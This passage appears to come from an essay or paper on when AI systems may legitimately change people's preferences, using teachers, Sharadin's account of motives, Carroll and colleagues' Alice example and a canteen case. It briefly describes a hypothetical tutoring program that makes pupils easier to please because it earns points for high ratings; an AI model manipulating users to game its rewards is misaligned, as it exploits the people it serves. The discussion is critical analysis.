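Teachers and therapists aim to change people, so a system that avoided all influence could do neither job. The mentors in Bonn and Cologne made children more generous, and the lessons in Istanbul made children more patient. Both would count as interference if compared with what would have happened anyway. Kanwal and Tran add that public health services deliberately try to change preferences that come from addiction or misinformation. They accept that limiting change relative to no intervention is the wrong standard when a person's preferences already reflect such harm.

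Sharadin's point about motives helps distinguish a teacher from a manipulator. A tutoring program that makes a pupil more curious because curiosity is good for her differs from one that makes her easier to please because it earns points for high ratings. A designer can reduce the risk of manipulation by not rewarding the program for ratings it can influence. But good motives don't always make influence acceptable. Diana may have every right to stay on the sofa even if her trainer has no stake in whether she exercises.

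Whether the person asked for the change also matters. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. She gave the first instruction for exactly this situation, but she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

Ana might ask the canteen to put vegetables first for three months because she wants to enjoy them more. If she is glad of it afterwards, she approves of the change both before and after it happens. But if she asks for the meat dish back after six weeks, the system has to choose which of her two requests to follow, and it can't work that out from her record of lunches.
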